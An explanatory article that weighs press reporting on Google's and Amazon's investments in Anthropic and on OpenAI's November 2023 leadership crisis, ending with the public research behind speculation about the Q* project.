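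Google had already stepped in by then or soon after. On 3 February 2023 the Financial Times reported that it had invested about $300 million in late 2022 for a stake of around 10%. Bloomberg's source put the investment at almost $400 million. Three larger deals followed in 2023, and The Wall Street Journal reported the terms of the last one:

| Made public in 2023 | Investor | Paid at once | Promised or optional | Who had it first |
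|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 February | Google | About $300 million | None reported | Financial Times |
| 23 May | Spark Capital, with Google and others | $450 million | None | The Information in March, on the fundraising; Anthropic, on the amount |
| 25 September | Amazon | $1.25 billion | Up to $2.75 billion more | Amazon and Anthropic |
| 27 October | Google | $500 million | $1.5 billion more over time | The Information, on the talks; The Wall Street Journal, on the terms |

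Together these come to $6.75 billion, but Anthropic received only $2.5 billion (37%) at the start. Headlines about "$4 billion from Amazon" and "$2 billion from Google" overstated what the company had received that autumn. Amazon paid its remaining $2.75 billion in March 2024.

The Information was most useful on what happened before and after the announcements. In early March it reported that Anthropic was seeking money at a valuation of more than $4.1 billion, which Anthropic left out when it announced the round in May. On 3 October, eight days after Amazon's deal, it reported that Anthropic was in talks to raise another $2 billion from Google and others, at a valuation of $20 billion to $30 billion. The Journal's report 24 days later confirmed both the investor and the sum. The valuation proved less accurate, as valuations leaked during a negotiation often reflect only what the seller hopes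 to get. In December The Information itself reported talks with a venture firm, Menlo Ventures, at $18.4 billion.

On 26 December the site reported that Anthropic was projecting annualized revenue of at least $850 million, or about $71 million a month, by the end of 2024. About three months earlier, Anthropic had told some investors to expect $500 million. Actual revenue exceeded the new projection, as Anthropic later put its annualized revenue at the beginning of 2025 at about $1 billion.

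### What Google and Amazon got

Google and Amazon each gained a customer as well as a stake in Anthropic. The Financial Times reported that Google's first deal required Anthropic to spend the money on Google's cloud. Under Amazon's deal, Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider, agreed to train future models on Amazon's own chips, and offered its models to Amazon's cloud customers. Some of each company's investment would return to it as cloud sales, much as in Microsoft's deal with OpenAI.

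The FTC's 2025 staff report covered Anthropic's partnerships with Google and Amazon alongside Microsoft's. The staff found that, besides equity and spending commitments, the cloud companies had obtained rights to be consulted on some decisions and access to sensitive technical and business information. They worried that these terms could make it harder for a developer to switch providers and give the cloud companies knowledge that their competitors lacked. Readers can't tell from the report which of these rights Google, Amazon or Microsoft holds.

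Britain's Competition and Markets Authority examined the two deals separately in 2024 and did not open a full investigation into either. It concluded that Google had not gained material influence over Anthropic. Amazon's deal fell outside the authority's powers because Anthropic's British sales and the companies' combined market share were too small, so that decision is little evidence of how much influence Amazon has.

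Court records that The New York Times obtained in 2025 showed that Google owned 14% of Anthropic, could not own more than 15%, and had no voting rights, board seat or board observer. Amazon's shares don't carry votes either.

### Whether Anthropic can stay independent

Anthropic's main answer is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it described publicly in September 2023, days before the Amazon deal. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but they hold a special class of shares that lets them elect a growing number of its directors, eventually a majority. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a legal form that allows directors to weigh a stated mission against shareholders' profits. When it announced Amazon's investment, Anthropic said Amazon would hold a minority stake and Anthropic's governance would not change.

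This arrangement has a gap because a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Google and Amazon can't do so with non-voting shares, but other investors might. Anthropic has said it included the provision because the trust is an experiment.

Control over computing may matter more than voting rights. A cloud company that supplies a developer's chips can influence its plans through prices, priority and delivery dates without electing a director. Having two competing suppliers gives Anthropic some protection that OpenAI lacked in 2023, when it depended on Microsoft alone, but Anthropic still needs at least one of them, and probably both, to keep supplying it.

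After winning an antitrust case over Google's search business, the US Department of Justice proposed making Google sell its stakes in AI companies. Anthropic objected that a forced sale would lower the company's value and make it harder to raise money. The department dropped the proposal in March 2025.

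## The firing of Sam Altman and the Q* reports

OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman on Friday 17 November 2023. OpenAI announced the decision itself, so no outlet broke the news. The Information published exclusives on the background to the firing and what the board did next, covering a dispute over safety, an approach to Anthropic and a research project named Q* (pronounced "Q star"). These exclusives were part of the coverage that won the SABEW award.

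### Five days in November

The Information published its first briefing on the firing at 1 p.m. San Francisco time. It gave the board's explanation that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. Within an hour, the site reported that OpenAI would hold an all-hands meeting for its shocked employees. The board had also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as a director, and he resigned that day.

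On Saturday investors tried to get Altman reinstated. Just after midnight on Monday, Microsoft's Satya Nadella announced that Altman, Brockman and others from OpenAI would join Microsoft. By 6:49 that morning, OpenAI's staff had signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the directors who had fired Altman.

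Efrati reported in *Sam Altman to Return as OpenAI CEO* that almost all of the 770 employees eventually joined the threat. Late on Tuesday 21 November, Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, told them that Altman had agreed in principle to come back. Adam D'Angelo was the only director to stay on the board. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, became its chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat.

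The Information had looked into Altman's outside interests four months earlier, in its July article on his "tangle of investments". *Behind the Scenes of Sam Altman’s Wild Ouster From OpenAI*, a press account of the crisis, reported that his growing list of AI ventures had made the directors wonder how OpenAI's technology might be used. But the people familiar with the board's thinking described a slow loss of trust and did not blame any one incident.

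### The safety explanation

On the evening Altman was fired, Jon Victor, Stephanie Palazzolo, Anissa Gardizy and Amir Efrati reported in The Information that the firing had followed arguments among employees about whether OpenAI was developing AI safely enough, citing people with knowledge of the situation. They also had a transcript of the all-hands meeting, where at least two employees asked Sutskever whether the firing amounted to a "coup" or a "hostile takeover".

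The transcript is strong evidence that employees asked the question, but weak evidence of why the board acted. The reporters wrote that some employees inferred from the question that Sutskever, one of the directors, may have thought Altman was commercializing the technology too fast. In the article, they wrote only that the firing "followed" the arguments. In its briefing on the article, the site went a little further and suggested that the divisions "could explain why Altman departed abruptly".

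The software developer Simon Willison (2023) wrote on his blog that an article in The Atlantic, whose reporting he called "outstanding", also strongly supported the theory of a clash between commercial speed and cautious research.

OpenAI's managers rejected the theory almost immediately. In a memo on 18 November, the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff the decision had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial, business, safety or privacy practices. Popular Science's *Actually, never mind, Sam Altman is back as OpenAI’s CEO* quotes the memo and notes that the firing surprised Lightcap. He was not a director, so his account was second-hand. Emmett Shear, whom the board made interim chief executive that weekend, also said the board had not fired Altman over a specific disagreement about safety, though he reportedly couldn't get its detailed reasoning in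 writing.

Helen Toner, who had voted for the firing, was better placed to know. When she left the board, she wrote that the decision was about the board's ability to supervise the company, and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". In March 2024 OpenAI announced that WilmerHale, an outside law firm hired by the new board to review the firing, had also attributed it to a loss of trust rather than to product safety. OpenAI published only a summary of the review.

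### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever gave the most detailed account from a director two years later, when Elon Musk's lawyers questioned him under oath on 1 October 2025 for Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He testified that before the firing he had written a 52-page memo for the three directors who later voted with him, Toner, D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever thought the board should dismiss Altman. He sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he expected Altman to make the discussions "disappear".

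Most of the examples in the deposition were about management. Sutskever complained that Altman had told him and another senior researcher, Jakub Pachocki, conflicting things about how the company would be run. When Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI, he wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired, and Sutskever faulted Altman for neither accepting nor refusing these conditions.

One example involved safety. OpenAI had a deployment safety board that reviewed models before release, and there was a dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo should go through it. Sutskever wrote that Altman had lied to Murati about what another executive, Jason Kwon, thought about this. The Information was therefore right that safety was part of the quarrel, but the complaint was about Altman's honesty and is not evidence that the directors thought the model was dangerous.

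Even that accusation was second-hand. It came from Murati, as did most or all of Sutskever's screenshots. Sutskever hadn't spoken to Kwon and didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review. He testified that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge", and that an inexperienced board had rushed the process. His deposition is good evidence of what he believed and told the other directors, but weaker evidence of what Altman had done. He also still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, neither of which gave him a reason to make its chief executive look worse.

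Sutskever's timing also fits poorly with a sudden break over safety. He had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was not "obviously friendly with Sam". He confirmed this account by Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter, but corrected her statement that he expected employees to cheer the firing. He said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes Hagey's book as a story of accusations and shifting alliances.

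The board's own quarrels probably mattered more than the staff's. In October 2023 Toner published an article that criticized OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman wanted her off the board, and Sutskever testified that he had supported this at one point. One contributor to *OpenAI facts from a weekend* (2023) on LessWrong, a forum where many readers worry about AI risk, thought this fight explained everything. The board had six members. If Sutskever sided with Altman and Brockman, the board was split three to three, and removing Toner would have given Altman a three-to-two majority and the power to choose new directors. Sutskever instead voted with the other side, making the vote four to two against Altman.

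This theory explains how the directors got their majority and why they might have hurried, but not why Sutskever had wanted Altman gone for a year. His memo is a better guide to that. A person familiar with Altman's perspective told The New Yorker that Altman admitted being "ham-fisted" in trying to remove a director but denied trying to manipulate the board.

### The approach to Anthropic

On 20 November Palazzolo reported in The Information that OpenAI's board had approached Dario Amodei about merging OpenAI with Anthropic, as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. She cited one person with direct knowledge. Amodei had quickly turned down the job, and it was unclear whether the merger proposal had led to serious talks. Reuters then reported the same approach, citing two people briefed on the matter. "Briefed" suggests they heard about it from someone else, so they may not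 have been fully independent of Palazzolo's source.

In her newsletter the next day, Palazzolo listed four people the board was known to have approached about the job: Amodei, Shear, the former GitHub chief executive Nat Friedman, and Alex Wang of the data company Scale AI. She thought Amodei would in some ways have made sense, given the divisions over safety before the firing. But Friedman and Wang were better known for running technology companies than for worrying about AI, so the list is weak evidence that the board wanted somebody more cautious.

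Sutskever's deposition confirmed that the merger talks took place. He recalled that on the Saturday, or possibly the Sunday, Toner told the other directors about a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. The directors then held a call with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the idea. He said the other directors were much more supportive, and that Toner seemed the most supportive. The talks ended very soon after they began because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, which he couldn't identify.

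Palazzolo's source and Reuters' two sources all said that the board approached Anthropic. Sutskever said he didn't know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her, although in his next sentence he spoke of Anthropic reaching out with the proposal. He had heard about the first contact from Toner, so Palazzolo's source, who had direct knowledge, is the stronger evidence on this point.

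The two accounts also differ in tone. The 2023 account described a rival who quickly said no. When Rocket Drew covered the deposition for The Information two years later, his opening sentence was about Anthropic's initial "excitement". Both can be true, since Amodei could have refused to leave Anthropic for OpenAI and still liked the idea of running the two together. The quick refusal was more flattering to Anthropic, which was then competing with OpenAI for researchers and customers. Palazzolo doesn't reveal in her opening paragraphs which company her source was close to.

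### Q* and the letter

After Altman's return was agreed, The Information published its third major report on 22 November, under the headline "OpenAI Made an AI Breakthrough Before Altman Firing, Stoking Excitement and Concern". Victor and Efrati wrote that OpenAI's researchers had built a model, Q*, that could solve mathematics problems it hadn't seen before. Understanding AI's *The real research behind the wild rumors about OpenAI’s Q* project* quotes their claim that the underlying advance would let the company develop "far more powerful artificial intelligence models".

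*OpenAI researchers warned board of AI breakthrough ahead of CEO ouster* (2023), which Reuters published the same day, added that several researchers had written to the board before the firing to warn of a discovery that could threaten humanity, according to two people familiar with the matter. The letter was one item on a longer list of the board's grievances. Reuters had not seen it, and the researchers who wrote it did not respond to requests for comment. The sources didn't specify the safety concerns it raised. Reuters also couldn't verify what Q* could do, which its source described as mathematics at the level of grade-school students.

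The Information had not reported a letter, as The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers reportedly warned internally about breakthrough AI discovery Q-Star* pointed out. Readers who saw the two stories together in other outlets could easily have missed this. TechRadar's *OpenAI's reported 'superintelligence' breakthrough is so big it nearly destroyed the company* cited The Information and opened by calling it "entirely possible" that OpenAI had solved superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human intelligence.

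A person familiar with the matter soon told The Verge that the board had never received such a letter and that research progress had played no part in the firing. Pixel Envy's *About That OpenAI ‘Breakthrough’* noted that The Verge had one source and Reuters had two. A week later, two people familiar with the board's thinking told The Messenger the same as The Verge's source, and added that it was unclear whether anyone had ever written such a letter, according to AllSides' *OpenAI Board Never Received Warning Letter About AI Breakthrough* (2023).

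Who the sources were matters more than how many there were, because The Verge and The Messenger may have spoken to the same person. People close to the directors should know what the directors received, but they might also have wanted to play down a story that made the board look panicked. Both sides could be partly right if researchers wrote a letter that never reached the board.

One of Reuters' sources said that OpenAI had acknowledged both Q* and a letter in a message to staff, but a company spokesperson said that Murati had only told employees what the media reports were about, without commenting on their accuracy. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI board’s ouster of Sam Altman followed potential AGI breakthrough* (2023) also quoted the spokesperson's statement. There is stronger evidence that the project existed. Two people familiar with it confirmed it to The Atlantic, though they doubted that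 it was impressive enough to cause dread. When The Verge asked Altman about Q* at the end of November, he declined to comment on "that unfortunate leak".

Palazzolo returned to the subject the following week in a newsletter headlined "Why OpenAI's Breakthrough Isn't a Harbinger for Humanity-Ending AGI". She described The Information's own article, fairly, as "a tad more circumspect" than Reuters' report, which had talked of a threat to humanity. She still thought that solving unseen problems was "a big deal", but she also cited Gary Marcus, a psychologist and critic of the AI industry, who had mocked the supposed breakthrough in reply to a screenshot of Bing denying that Australia exists.

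Many readers worried about AI risk were cautious about the letter, though they had more reason than most to take it seriously. On LessWrong, one commenter said they would bet against the story, citing Shear's statement, and another wanted "Reuters reports" added to the headline. A third observed that the spokesperson, whose statement The Verge had presented as a refutation, hadn't denied that a letter existed. On the Effective Altruism Forum, whose readers often share these worries, *Possible OpenAI's Q* breakthrough and DeepMind's AlphaGo-type* repeated a stronger claim, that Murati had told employees the letter "precipitated the board's actions". The fuller Reuters text doesn't attribute that claim to her. Much of the discussion on both forums was about how Q* might work.

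### The research behind the guesses

OpenAI hadn't published anything about Q*, so outsiders looked for clues in older papers. An article in Understanding AI, a newsletter by a journalist with a computer science degree, is the clearest guide to those papers.

A language model does better on a word problem if it writes out its steps. Suppose Susan gets five apples, then six more, and eats three. The model can write 5 + 6 = 11 and then 11 − 3 = 8. It has seen many sums like these in training, but it may never have seen a long calculation that combines a dozen of them.

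Written working also gives a second model something to check. In 2021 OpenAI had a model write 100 solutions to each grade-school problem, and a "verifier" model chose the best. A small model with a small verifier did about as well as a model 30 times larger on its own. In May 2023 OpenAI reported that a verifier did better still if it graded every step instead of only the finished solution. To train it, the company paid people to assess 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, which is about 11 steps each. Over that length, small errors add up. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance that all 11 steps are right is:

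0.95¹¹ ≈ 0.57

A verifier that spots the first bad step lets the system drop that attempt and try another.

Some problems also require searching. The newsletter's author asked GPT-4 to assign 15 wedding guests to five tables, though several of them refused to sit together. GPT-4 filled three tables sensibly, but the remaining guests wouldn't fit. No single choice had been a mistake, so the only remedy was to go back and try a different arrangement. In May 2023, researchers at Princeton and Google DeepMind had proposed a method for this called Tree of Thoughts, in which a model explores several lines of reasoning and abandons those that fail. DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, had used a similar search to beat Lee Sedol in 2016. One network suggested promising moves and another judged the positions they led to.

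All of that was published work. The guess was that Q* combined the pieces, with a language model proposing steps, a verifier checking them and a search through the possibilities. OpenAI would then train the whole system by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. The name seemed to fit, because researchers in that field use Q for the expected reward of an action. OpenAI's hiring of Noam Brown, who had built programs that played poker and the board game Diplomacy, seemed to fit too. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought it likely that Brown was working on Q*. But the newsletter's author said he had no inside sources. He also saw a gap in the theory. As late as May 2023 OpenAI was paying people to check solutions, and a system can't learn from millions of its own attempts unless a computer can do the checking.

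Brown had written in June 2023 that a general search method might make answers 1,000 times more costly, and asked what people would pay for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI, as the same newsletter reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

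In July 2024 Reuters reported that OpenAI had a reasoning project called Strawberry, formerly known as Q*. That September OpenAI released a preview of o1, which press reports had identified as Strawberry. o1 works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, and OpenAI said that reinforcement learning had taught it to notice its mistakes and try other approaches. The outsiders had therefore guessed well about the training and the step-by-step reasoning. It is less clear whether they were also right about an AlphaGo-style search, since o1 can abandon a bad approach within a single chain of reasoning, without a separate program to explore the branches.
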